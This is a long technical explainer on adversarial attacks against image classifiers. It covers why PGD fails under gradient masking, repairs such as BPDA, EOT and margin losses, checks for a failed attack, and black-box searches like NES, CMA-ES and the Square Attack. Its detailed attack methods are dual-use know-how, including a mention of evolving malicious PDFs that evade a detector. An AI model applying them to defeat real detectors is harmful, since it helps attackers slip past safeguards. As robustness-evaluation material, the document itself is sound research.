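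Croce and Hein showed that large logits can make PGD fail, using a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which changes no decision, and ran 100 PGD steps with cross-entropy each time. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made the robustness estimate much more accurate. An evaluator can detect the problem by counting zeros in the gradient, and can fix it by rescaling the logits or using a loss that works on them directly, such as the margin loss or DLR.

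The same thing can happen in a model with no defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. For one image, a ResNet-20 gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the second class should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but this is below the normal range of 32-bit floating-point numbers, so both the probability and the gradient came out as zero. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 had a usable gradient.

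A ResNet-20 trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles had zero gradient at the first PGD step for all 1,000 bubbles tested. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left this network with 100% accuracy even at an ε of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. With the margin loss, accuracy at that ε was 0%. Random starting points don't reliably fix the problem, because the gradient can still be zero after the first step.

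Defensive distillation also made the network overconfident, which hid the defence's weakness. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports that a distilled network had 95% accuracy under the original attack and 99% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Accuracy fell to 1% when PGD used the logits instead of the probabilities, and to 0% under Auto-PGD with DLR.

DLR can fail too. Pintor and colleagues tested a defence with an extra class for suspicious inputs. The defence's scores tended to be nearly equal under attack, which made DLR's denominator extremely small. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 20% with DLR and to 2% with cross-entropy, so running both losses is worthwhile.

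### Preprocessing that blocks the gradient

Many defences clean an image before classifying it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so PGD has no gradient to follow back to the original pixels.

Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Each iteration runs the real preprocessing g on the way forward but uses the gradient of a smooth substitute on the way back. Because a cleaned image closely resembles the original, the simplest substitute is a function that leaves the image unchanged:

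$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies the step to the uncleaned one. The real preprocessing must stay in the forward pass, because when Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times weaker or failed completely. BPDA also often needs more iterations because its gradients are approximate.

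Thermometer encoding, one of the defences broken with BPDA, turns each colour value into a string of bits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 0.031, about 8/255, under an attack they had built for it. Their own results suggested that this attack was too weak, because adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%. BPDA reduced it to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

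Some preprocessing has a derivative but is too deep for the gradient to remain usable, as with PixelDefend's many repair steps. BPDA skips those steps when computing the gradient, and it reduced accuracy to 9% at about 8/255, compared with the 46% reported in the PixelDefend paper. This is close to the 10% that Uesato and colleagues reached with SPSA, although the two attacks work very differently.

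Another repair is to change what the attacker searches over. If the preprocessing moves every image onto a set of "clean" images, the attacker can search within that set by varying the input z to a differentiable function h that produces only images in the set. Perfect preprocessing would leave h(z) unchanged, so the gradient only has to pass through the classifier and h. Defense-GAN preprocesses an image of a digit by replacing it with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's outputs and found adversarial examples among them. But Defense-GAN finds the nearest image only approximately, and its errors made some of these examples fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

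### Randomised models

A defence can also behave randomly on each query, as stochastic activation pruning does by switching off randomly chosen neurons. Each gradient then describes one random version of the network, while the next query uses another. The clearest sign of this is that gradients computed repeatedly at the same input differ.

The repair, expectation over transformation (EOT), is to attack the average output. For a random transformation t,

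$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

so the average of several gradients, each from a new random draw, estimates the gradient of the average output. Averaging k draws divides the random error by √k. With ten draws per step, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning to 0% at an ε of 0.031. Its designers had only tested it with a single gradient step.

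The attack should also make new random draws at every step. Another defence randomly resizes and pads ImageNet pictures. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of resizing patterns, measured 32.8% accuracy and dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally impossible. Their adversarial examples had overfitted to the fixed patterns. With new draws at each step, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0%, and Uesato and colleagues reduced it to 1% within a much smaller ball of radius 2/255.

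A randomised model may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as a failure. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on the resizing defence as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten runs, and they still reduced its accuracy to 0%.

### The 2018 review of nine defences

These attacks came from a review by Athalye and colleagues of nine defence papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. The papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks completely defeated six of those and partly defeated the seventh, each under the threat model specified in its own paper.

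| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
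| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The perturbation limits differ between rows, so the table does not rank the defences. It shows thermometer encoding, the input transformations and PixelDefend without the adversarial training that their designers also proposed. The reported results for the last two defences held up because their designers had already attacked them properly. The figure for cascade adversarial training is low, but its designers had reported a similar one.

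After Carlini and colleagues published their evaluation guidelines in 2019, researchers continued to overestimate the robustness of new defences. Pintor and colleagues count 13 such cases, each found by other researchers.

### Rough loss surfaces

An exact gradient can still point the wrong way. Suppose the loss along one direction is L(d) = d + 0.01 sin(1000d). Its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000d), which is negative at about 47% of points, and at those points PGD steps backwards. Yet moving forward by 8/255 from any point raises the loss by at least 0.011, because the linear term adds 0.031 and the sine term can subtract at most 0.02.

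The k-winners-take-all defence produces a surface like this. It keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, so a tiny change in the image can change which neurons are active. Pintor and colleagues measured 67% accuracy under the original PGD attack, 35% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 28% with DLR. They then averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points near the current image, ran more iterations and kept the best point found. This reduced accuracy to 9%, and on some images the loss was still rising at the end, so the true accuracy may be lower.

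A loss surface is rough when the loss changes sharply between neighbouring points. Pintor and colleagues sample 100 points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 and raise a warning if the loss differs from its central value by 10% or more on average. An attack within an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 can move every pixel by about 0.031, so a 10% change in loss within 0.001 is a bad sign for the attack.

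### Catastrophic overfitting

Standard adversarial training runs several PGD steps on every batch of images. Faster versions use a single FGSM step, but they can collapse partway through training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls this collapse catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to 0%, even on the training images. The network overfits to the attack rather than to the training data. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that as PGD accuracy collapsed, FGSM accuracy jumped on both training and test images.

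FGSM works only if the loss is roughly linear across the perturbation ball. According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), the network develops sharp curvature close to the data points, so the gradient at the starting image no longer predicts the loss a full step away. This shows up as a large gap between the average loss at the points FGSM finds and at those PGD finds.

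Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse of a CIFAR-10 network batch by batch. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training data, with most of the drop in just 75 batches. Over the 200 to 300 batches before that drop, the direction of the training attack gradually stopped matching PGD's. During the collapse, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%.

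This kind of masking fools short attacks, but a longer PGD run exposes it easily. It mainly misleads people who monitor training with FGSM or a few PGD steps. *Fast is better than free* recommends measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopping training when that accuracy drops.

The reason training does not recover is less settled. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights, which was still robust. Along the straight line between the two, the training loss varied by at most 7.5% while 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Minimising the loss would therefore do little to reverse the collapse. Resetting the weights to their average whenever robustness dropped prevented lasting collapse in every run of Pan's own training method, but it did not do so in plain FGSM training, where the average also drifted. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism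 Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead compare the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger in its input.

### Bad settings and lost successes

PGD can fail because of its settings even when the gradient is reliable. If it keeps returning to the same points, it is cycling, and a shorter or adaptive step fixes this. If the loss is still rising when the run ends, the attack has not converged and needs more iterations or longer steps.

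Pintor and colleagues give two examples of PGD failing. An ensemble of deliberately diverse networks had 48% accuracy under ten PGD steps and 0% under 100. Another defence had 77% accuracy under a version of PGD that didn't normalise the gradient, so small gradients produced tiny steps. Normalising the gradient and increasing the iterations from 50 to 100 reduced accuracy to 1%.

They also measured how often an attack loses a success by returning the last point of a run instead of the best one, as common attack libraries do. On the k-winners-take-all network, this happened on 23% of the images. Lost successes are especially likely on rough surfaces, where a single step can undo a misclassification, and keeping the best point prevents them with almost no extra computation.

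### Tests for a failed attack

An evaluator can often tell that an attack has failed without knowing why, because a sound attack could not produce certain results. Athalye and colleagues list several of these warning signs.

If ε is large enough, the ball contains every image, including clear pictures of other classes. Accuracy must then be zero unless the model assigns every image the same label. The ballot network failed this test by keeping 100% accuracy at 255/255.

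Accuracy must also never rise as ε grows, because a larger ball contains all the points of a smaller one. When Mahmood and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on a harder set of ballot marks, its accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy rose from 16.8% at 4/255 to 30.4% at 8/255 and 64.7% at 16/255. With the margin loss, it was 0% at all three values of ε. VGG-16's accuracy rose from 0% at 64/255 to 45.3% at 255/255.

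Both tests can miss a bad estimate. Twins, an image classifier from the same experiments, passed both under cross-entropy, with 24.3% accuracy at ε = 4/255 and 0% at every larger ε. With the margin loss, its accuracy at 4/255 was only 1.1%.

These checks can also flag a problem when the robustness estimate is fine. A small convolutional network kept 50% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack at a radius of 255/255. The attack failed only at larger radii, since at 8/255 the network's accuracy was 82.5% with cross-entropy and 82.4% with the margin loss.

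An attack that cannot use the model's gradients should not find failures that PGD misses. This applies to gradient-free searches, adversarial examples transferred from another network, and random sampling, for which Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more points in the ball. Against thermometer encoding, transferred examples beat PGD by 13 points. A single gradient step also should not beat a long PGD run.

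Passing this test is weaker evidence, because a gradient-free search may run out of queries and transfer works only if the two networks share weaknesses. The autoencoder defence that Uesato and colleagues attacked lost almost no accuracy to transferred examples, but PGD on the complete model reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Finally, accuracy should level off as the evaluator adds steps and restarts. If it is still falling, the attack needs more of them. But a level curve can also mean that PGD is stuck, because accuracy stays flat from the start when the gradients are zero and soon flattens when the attack cycles. The test shows whether more steps or restarts would help, but not whether a different loss or search would.

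### Automatic indicators

Pintor and colleagues turned these ideas into six automatic checks, which they call indicators of attack failure. Each check compares a quantity measured during the attack with a threshold and has a corresponding fix.

| What the check examines | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient | It is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA, or a loss on the logits |
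| The loss at 100 nearby random points | It differs by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over random draws or nearby points |
| All points the attack visited | One was misclassified, but the final one is not | Return the best point |
| The best loss over the last ten steps | It improved by at least 1% of its total range | More steps or a longer step |
| An example made on a substitute model | It fools the substitute but not the real model | Attack the complete defence |
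| An attack with unlimited ε | It fails | Change the loss |

They tried the checks on seven defences whose original attacks had been too weak, using 100 images for each. Every defence triggered at least one warning, and repairing the attacks reduced accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%. No check raised a warning for an undefended network with 0% accuracy under attack or an adversarially trained one with 48%.

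The unlimited-ε check was harder to interpret on six further robust models, most of them from RobustBench. Both versions of Auto-PGD triggered it on every model, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. For five of the models, however, the unlimited attack failed on only two to five of the ten images tested. The ballot results show that an attack can fail in a huge ball and still be accurate at 8/255, so these warnings justify a closer look but do not show that the published figures are far off. The sixth model is more suspicious because the attack failed on all ten images and measured accuracy at 8/255 was 90%.

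The checks take little compute because they need no long gradient-free search, but they detect only known failures. Pintor and colleagues compare them to software tests and warn that a stronger attack might still succeed when every check passes.

### What the path of an attack can show

Another approach is to record the whole path of a PGD run. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* does this for two clothing classifiers, adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Under attack at ε = 0.1, their average final losses differed by only 0.05, but at ε = 0.2 their robust accuracies were 8.4% and 68.2%. The paper takes this as evidence that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness.

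The comparison is weaker than it looks because the similar loss curves came from attacks at 0.1, where the robust accuracies were also similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%. The 60-point gap appeared only at 0.2, and the study does not show the loss curves there.

It also describes the networks' gradient alignment as similar. Gradient alignment is the cosine similarity between the gradients of successive steps, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At the first step, however, it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, which was the more robust network. Low alignment alone is therefore not a sign of masking, nor is high alignment a sign of robustness.

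The number of steps before the first misclassification separated the networks better. The undefended network usually failed after one step, while many images on the network trained at 0.2 survived all twenty. Part of this difference is true by definition, because the share of images that survive every step is the run's measured robust accuracy. The timing is still useful, because if many images fail near the end of a run, a longer run will probably find more failures.

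### Separating masking from robustness

A defence can both mask its gradients and make attacks genuinely harder. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) had to separate these two effects in defences that compress and reconstruct each ImageNet image before classifying it. The compressors were neural networks, so PGD could compute gradients through them.

One compressor, Hyperprior, seemed almost immune to PGD. Accuracy was 78.7% on unaltered pictures and 78.8% under PGD at 4/255. But an attack designed without regard to the compressor reduced accuracy to 48.8%, which already showed that PGD was failing. When Räber and colleagues then applied BPDA, accuracy fell to 10.9% with the identity function as the substitute and to 1.0% with a network trained to imitate the compressor.

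They also replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with random noise and ran 400 steps. At 16/255, accuracy was 77.8% with the real gradient and 76.6% with noise, so the real gradient was no more useful to the attacker than a random direction.

CRDR, a compressor with adjustable realism, behaved differently. At its high setting it fills in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, to make the result look like a natural photograph. At 4/255, ten PGD steps with the real gradient left 35.9% accuracy, while BPDA left 47.6% with the imitation network and 56.4% with the identity function, so the real gradient was informative. But ten steps were far too few, as the next table shows for the high setting.

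| PGD steps | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.1% | 24.4% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 23.3% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 19.9% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 19.2% | 6.5% | 1.3% |

Accuracy falls towards zero as ε grows, and at 4/255 it nearly levels off with more steps, as expected if the attack works. After 400 steps at 4/255, accuracy at the low-realism setting was only 7.7%. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism provides real robustness. Some of the gap between the high- and low-realism settings reflects their accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was 62.0% and 46.1% respectively. But the high setting also kept a larger share of that accuracy under attack, 31% compared with 17%.

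The standard deviation of the loss around successful attacks was 0.05 for the bare classifier and over 0.3 for CRDR at both settings, so the compressor makes the loss surface rougher. The roughness is similar at both settings, which suggests that gradient masking does not explain the difference between them, but masking may still inflate both accuracies. All the attacks in these comparisons used PGD, and those aimed at misclassification used cross-entropy. An attack with the margin loss or a gradient-free search could lower the 19.2% accuracy further.

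## Running an evolution strategy

In the 1960s and 1970s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced evolution strategies (ES), which search by scoring random variations. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011) gave them a more mathematical basis in *Natural Evolution Strategies* (NES), and Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used NES to attack image classifiers in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. Their attack runs PGD with a gradient that NES estimates from queries.

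### One step of NES

For the current image x, one iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw a random direction u, which has one independent number from a standard Gaussian distribution for every colour value.
2. Query the model at x + σu and at x − σu, and compute the loss at both points. The width σ sets how far the samples spread.
3. Subtract the second loss from the first, divide by 2σ, and multiply u by the result.
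4. Repeat lines 1 to 3 for n directions and average the results.
5. Take an ordinary PGD sign step with that average in place of the gradient, then project, clip and check the new point.

Lines 1 to 4 compute the estimate

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\;u_i$$

The fraction is roughly the slope of the loss along uᵢ. Directions that raise the loss get a positive weight, and directions that lower it get a negative weight, which reverses them.

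The table works through an example using the two-pixel classifier from the discussion of PGD, starting from the unchanged image with σ = 0.01. The classifier's margin loss is 2d₁ − d₂ − 0.30, so the true gradient is (2, −1).

| Direction u | Loss at +σu | Loss at −σu | Slope | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | −0.285 | −0.315 | 1.5 | (1.5, 0.75) |
| (0.5, −1) | −0.280 | −0.320 | 2.0 | (1, −2) |
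| Average | | | | (1.25, −0.625) |

With only the first pair, the attack would raise both pixels, which is wrong for the second. A pair measures the slope only along its own direction, and (1, 0.5) points uphill overall because the increase from the first pixel is larger than the decrease from the second. Adding the second pair gives (1.25, −0.625), which is the true gradient times 0.625, so both signs are correct after four queries.

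The average is exactly proportional to the gradient because the two directions are at right angles and equally long. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Ilyas and colleagues describe NES as measuring finite differences along random axes. When there are far fewer directions than dimensions, though, the estimate leaves out most of the gradient.

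Opposite pairs cancel the part of the loss that both points share. With only the first row's query at +σu, the estimate would be −0.285 / 0.01 × (1, 0.5) = (−28.5, −14.25). This estimate points the wrong way and comes almost entirely from the constant −0.30. Averaging over enough unpaired samples would also remove the constant, but slowly.

Ilyas and colleagues used 50 samples per estimate, a σ of 0.001 and steps of 0.01 in an l-infinity ball of radius 0.05, and added momentum. In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) got better results when they divided the estimate by its Euclidean length instead of taking its sign. This may be because a sign step moves every colour value by the full amount, even where the estimate is mostly noise.

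The attack is simpler than the method it comes from because it keeps the width σ and shape of the Gaussian fixed. Wierstra and colleagues learn both during the search, and *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) calls this kind of adaptation a defining feature of evolution strategies. For a typical sample, the plain gradient moves the centre by an amount proportional to 1/σ, so the updates become unstable as the search narrows to locate an optimum. The "natural" gradient corrects this by measuring a step by how much it changes the sampling distribution. With a fixed σ, the correction only multiplies the estimate by a constant, which doesn't affect a sign step. Ilyas and colleagues describe their attack as closer to gradient-based methods than to evolutionary ones.

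### What NES climbs

NES does not follow the gradient of the loss at x, even with unlimited samples. It follows the gradient of the average loss over a Gaussian cloud around x:

$$J_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_u\big[L(x+\sigma u)\big]=\int L(z)\,\pi(z;x)\,dz$$

Here π(z; x) is the density of a Gaussian of width σ centred on x. Moving x changes only the density, whose gradient with respect to x is π(z; x)(z − x)/σ². Substituting this and writing z = x + σu gives

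$$\nabla J_\sigma(x)=\int L(z)\,\frac{z-x}{\sigma^2}\,\pi(z;x)\,dz=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[L(x+\sigma u)\,u\big]$$

The right-hand side needs only loss values. Since u and −u are equally likely, opposite pairs have the same average, so ĝ estimates this gradient. If the loss is differentiable, Roith and colleagues use a standard identity for Gaussians to rewrite the result as

$$\nabla J_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_u\big[\nabla L(x+\sigma u)\big]$$

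NES therefore climbs along the average of the gradients at all the points it might have sampled.

Suppose the loss along one colour value is f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x), a steady rise with ripples on it. The true slope is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which swings between −4 and 6 and is negative at about 44% of points. PGD steps backwards at all of those. Averaging over a Gaussian keeps the steady rise and shrinks the ripples by a factor of exp(−50²σ²/2), so the smoothed slope is

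$$1+5\,e^{-1250\,\sigma^2}\cos(50x)$$

With σ = 0.05 the factor is 0.044, and the slope stays between about 0.78 and 1.22. It points the right way everywhere.

Smoothing also flattens useful features. A bell-shaped peak of width w in one dimension keeps only w/√(w² + σ²) of its height. The next table compares the two effects, using a peak of width 0.01.

| σ | Range of the smoothed slope | Height the peak keeps |
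|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −3.99 to 5.99 | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | −3.41 to 5.41 | 71% |
| 0.02 | −2.03 to 4.03 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 0.78 to 1.22 | 20% |

No σ in the table both removes the ripples and preserves the peak. The slope becomes positive everywhere only once σ exceeds about 0.036. In two dimensions, a peak of the same width would keep 4% of its height at σ = 0.05, so an adversarial region that is small in many directions almost disappears from the smoothed loss.

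Ilyas and colleagues chose the width in the top row. At that width, NES gives a noisy estimate of the gradient PGD already used, including the parts that misdirected PGD. If both PGD and NES with a tiny σ fail on a model with a rough loss surface, they may therefore have failed for the same reason. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) warn in *Square Attack* that gradient masking affects attacks based on finite differences as well as those with full access to the model.

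How well NES handles flat regions also depends on σ. If a model rounds colour values to a coarse grid and one value lies 0.01 below a threshold, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 moves it across in about 16% of draws, and the gradient estimate reflects the change in loss. With σ = 0.001, the threshold is ten standard deviations away, so no realistic number of samples would cross it. If the cross-entropy rounds to zero at every sampled point, NES gets stuck as PGD does, and using the margin loss again fixes the problem.

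Whether σ is small depends on the number of dimensions, d, because a Gaussian sample lands about σ√d from x. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that the ES update becomes an ordinary gradient step as d grows if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. If σ shrinks more slowly, the samples leave any fixed neighbourhood of x. For CIFAR-10, 1/√d is 0.018, a rough guide to the σ at which the behaviour changes.

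A large σ also puts samples outside the perturbation ball. With σ = 0.05 and ε = 8/255, more than half of the colour values in a sample taken around the original image lie outside the permitted range. The evaluator may query such points to estimate a slope, but a misclassification there does not count. Projecting each sample before querying keeps it inside the ball, but Roith and colleagues point out that many different samples then map to the same point, which creates flat regions and slightly weakens the search. For l-infinity, the evaluator can instead write the image as x + ε tanh(s) and search over s, which can take any value. A diagonal version of CMA-ES (described below) failed on 0.5% of targeted CIFAR-10 attacks with projected samples and on none with this substitution.

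Smoothing can also provide a useful gradient when the attacker sees only labels, which change too abruptly to have one. Ilyas and colleagues start from an image of the class they want the model to output, add many small random perturbations, and average how highly the model ranks that class across the perturbed copies. This average changes gradually as the image approaches a decision boundary, so NES can estimate its gradient and increase it.

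### Other ways to use samples

The other gradient-free searches differ in what they carry from one step to the next and in how they use the scores.

| Method | What it keeps | How it moves |
|---|---|---|
| NES attack | One image, a fixed σ | Steps along a gradient estimated from Gaussian directions |
| SPSA | One image, a fixed δ | Steps along a gradient estimated from ±1 directions |
| (1+1)-ES | The best image so far, a step size | Jumps to a random variation if it scores higher |
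| CMA-ES | A mean, a step size, a covariance matrix | Shifts the mean towards the best samples and reshapes the distribution |
| Genetic algorithm | A population of images | Replaces weak members with mutated mixtures of strong ones |
| Consensus-based optimisation | A population of images | Pulls every member towards a weighted average and adds noise |
| Square Attack | The best image so far, a schedule of sizes | Recolours a random square if that raises the loss |

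**SPSA.** Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation differs from NES mainly in its direction v, whose entries are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its general formula divides the loss difference by each entry of v, whereas NES multiplies by it. The two operations give the same result when the entries are ±1, but dividing by a Gaussian entry close to zero would give a very large value. On the two-pixel classifier, the slopes along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 1 and 3. Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (1, 1) and (3, −3), and their average, (2, −1), is exactly the gradient.

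SPSA also smooths the loss, but less evenly. In the ripple example, it compares the two points at distance δ on either side, so with δ = 0.05 its slope estimate ranges from −0.20 to 2.20 and is still sometimes wrong. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA with up to 8,192 samples per step and fed the estimates to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each colour value. They found SPSA and NES within one percentage point of each other on an undefended ImageNet network at every sample size they tried, and considered the choice between gradient-free optimisers relatively unimportant. Their evidence comes mostly from methods that estimate a slope, so this conclusion is less convincing for the searches below.

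A **(1+1)-ES** uses one parent and one offspring. It adds random noise to its current image, queries the model on the result, and keeps whichever image has the higher loss. Under the usual one-fifth rule, it lengthens its steps when more than a fifth of recent proposals succeed and shortens them otherwise. Rescaling the loss has no effect because the search only compares losses. On a randomised model, a score that is high by chance can block better candidates for the rest of the run unless the evaluator scores the current image again.

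**CMA-ES.** Covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy draws λ samples from a Gaussian with mean m, overall width σ and covariance matrix C, which describes how far the cloud stretches in each direction. Hansen (2016) gives the next mean in *The CMA Evolution Strategy* as a weighted average of the best μ samples:

$$m\leftarrow\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}w_i\,x_{i:\lambda},\qquad w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge w_\mu>0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

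The notation x_{i:λ} stands for the sample with the i-th best score. Suppose four samples on the two-pixel classifier are (0.03, −0.01), (−0.01, −0.03), (0.01, 0.02) and (−0.02, 0.01). Their losses, leaving out the constant, are 0.07, 0.01, 0 and −0.05. Giving the best sample a weight of 2/3 and the second best a weight of 1/3 moves the mean from (0, 0) to about (0.017, −0.017), which raises the loss by 0.05.

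The algorithm then adapts the matrix so that future samples are more likely to fall along directions that have worked. *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) separates this update into two parts. The rank-μ part uses the steps of the best samples in the current generation, and the rank-one part uses the evolution path, a running record of how the mean has moved over many generations. A similar path controls σ, which grows when successive moves point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out.

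On a quadratic loss, the ideal covariance matrix is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, up to a constant factor. Hansen notes strong evidence for this relation but no rigorous proof. A search with the ideal covariance matrix climbs a long, narrow ridge as easily as a round hill, whereas NES with a fixed round cloud wastes most of its samples off the ridge. For a CIFAR-10 image, the covariance matrix has 4.7 million distinct entries, so attackers often keep only its diagonal or search over a smaller image.

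In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) compared three of these methods on ImageNet networks, searching over a 32-by-32 perturbation enlarged to fit the image. On an ordinary ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, CMA-ES fooled the model on 99.9% of images, NES on 89.8% and (1+1)-ES on 70.7%. They suggest that CMA-ES benefits from its population of 25 samples. But they ran NES with a population of one, which gives a very noisy gradient estimate. With 50 samples, Roith and colleagues' NES failed on 0.2% of images for the same architecture, ε and query limit. Other settings differed too, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a properly configured NES performs.

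**Genetic algorithms** keep a population of candidates. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general scheme. In each generation, the algorithm selects parents by their scores, produces offspring by recombination and mutation, and then selects survivors from the parents and offspring together. For images, recombination can take some colour values from one parent and the rest from the other. This helps when the parents contain separate useful changes, but it can destroy both when each parent's changes only work as a set.

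Genetic algorithms don't need a continuous input, so they can attack files such as PDFs, which a gradient step could not edit directly. Ilyas and colleagues mention an attack that evolved malicious PDF files until a detector classed them as harmless, even though they still behaved maliciously.

**Consensus-based optimisation.** This method also keeps a population, usually called particles. At each step it computes a consensus point in which high-loss particles count for more:

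$$c=\frac{\sum_i e^{\alpha L(x_i)}\,x_i}{\sum_i e^{\alpha L(x_i)}}$$

With two particles at losses of −0.1 and −0.3 and α = 10, the better one gets 88% of the weight. Every particle then moves towards the consensus point c and receives random noise in proportion to its distance from c, so its search narrows as it gets closer.

Roith and colleagues relate this method to NES through a variant called consensus hopping, in which every particle jumps straight to c and the noise has a fixed size. With infinitely many samples and suitable settings, consensus hopping and NES both approximate gradient steps. They performed almost identically as attacks. The original method, with its scattered population, can behave differently. On the Rastrigin function, a standard two-dimensional test with many local optima, it found the global optimum, while NES and consensus hopping stopped at a worse local one.

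Consensus-based optimisation needed fewer queries than NES for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and untargeted attacks on ImageNet, but it failed slightly more often than NES in targeted attacks on all three ImageNet networks. Roith and colleagues suggest this is because the consensus is a weighted average of points in the ball, so it lies inside the ball and keeps drawing particles inwards, while the hard-to-find adversarial regions may lie at the boundary.

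### Random search and the Square Attack

Random search proposes a change, keeps it if the loss improves, and otherwise discards it. Examples include the (1+1)-ES and the Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose proposals are designed for images and for the shape of the norm ball.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel, add +ε or −ε at random, then clip to the valid range.
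2. Look up the current side length h in the schedule.
3. Choose a random position for a square of h by h pixels.
4. For each colour channel, choose +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every value in the square.
5. Clip the result to the ball and to the valid range.
6. Query the model. If the margin loss is higher than the best so far, keep the new image. Otherwise discard it.
7. Stop if the classifier errs or the queries run out. If not, go back to line 2.

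The 2ε in line 4 flips values from one side of the box to the other, so a value at −ε moves to +ε. A value already at +ε overshoots, and clipping returns it to +ε. Each proposal therefore recolours a whole square with the largest permitted change. The search is always at a corner of the box, except where a colour value is too close to 0 or 1 to allow the full change.

With one-pixel squares on the two-pixel classifier, this search can get from the worst corner to the best in two accepted moves. At the worst corner, (−0.12, 0.12), the margin loss is −0.66. Flipping the first pixel raises it to −0.18, and flipping the second raises it to 0.06, where the classifier misclassifies the input. PGD with a step size of 0.05 took five steps from the same corner.

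The side length shrinks during the run, much as Auto-PGD shortens its steps. The evaluator sets the initial value of p, the share of the image that a square covers, and the attack halves p at fixed points. The schedule below is for a run of 10,000 iterations on a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image, with p starting at 5%.

| From iteration | Share of the image | Side of the square in pixels |
|---|---|---|
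| 1 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
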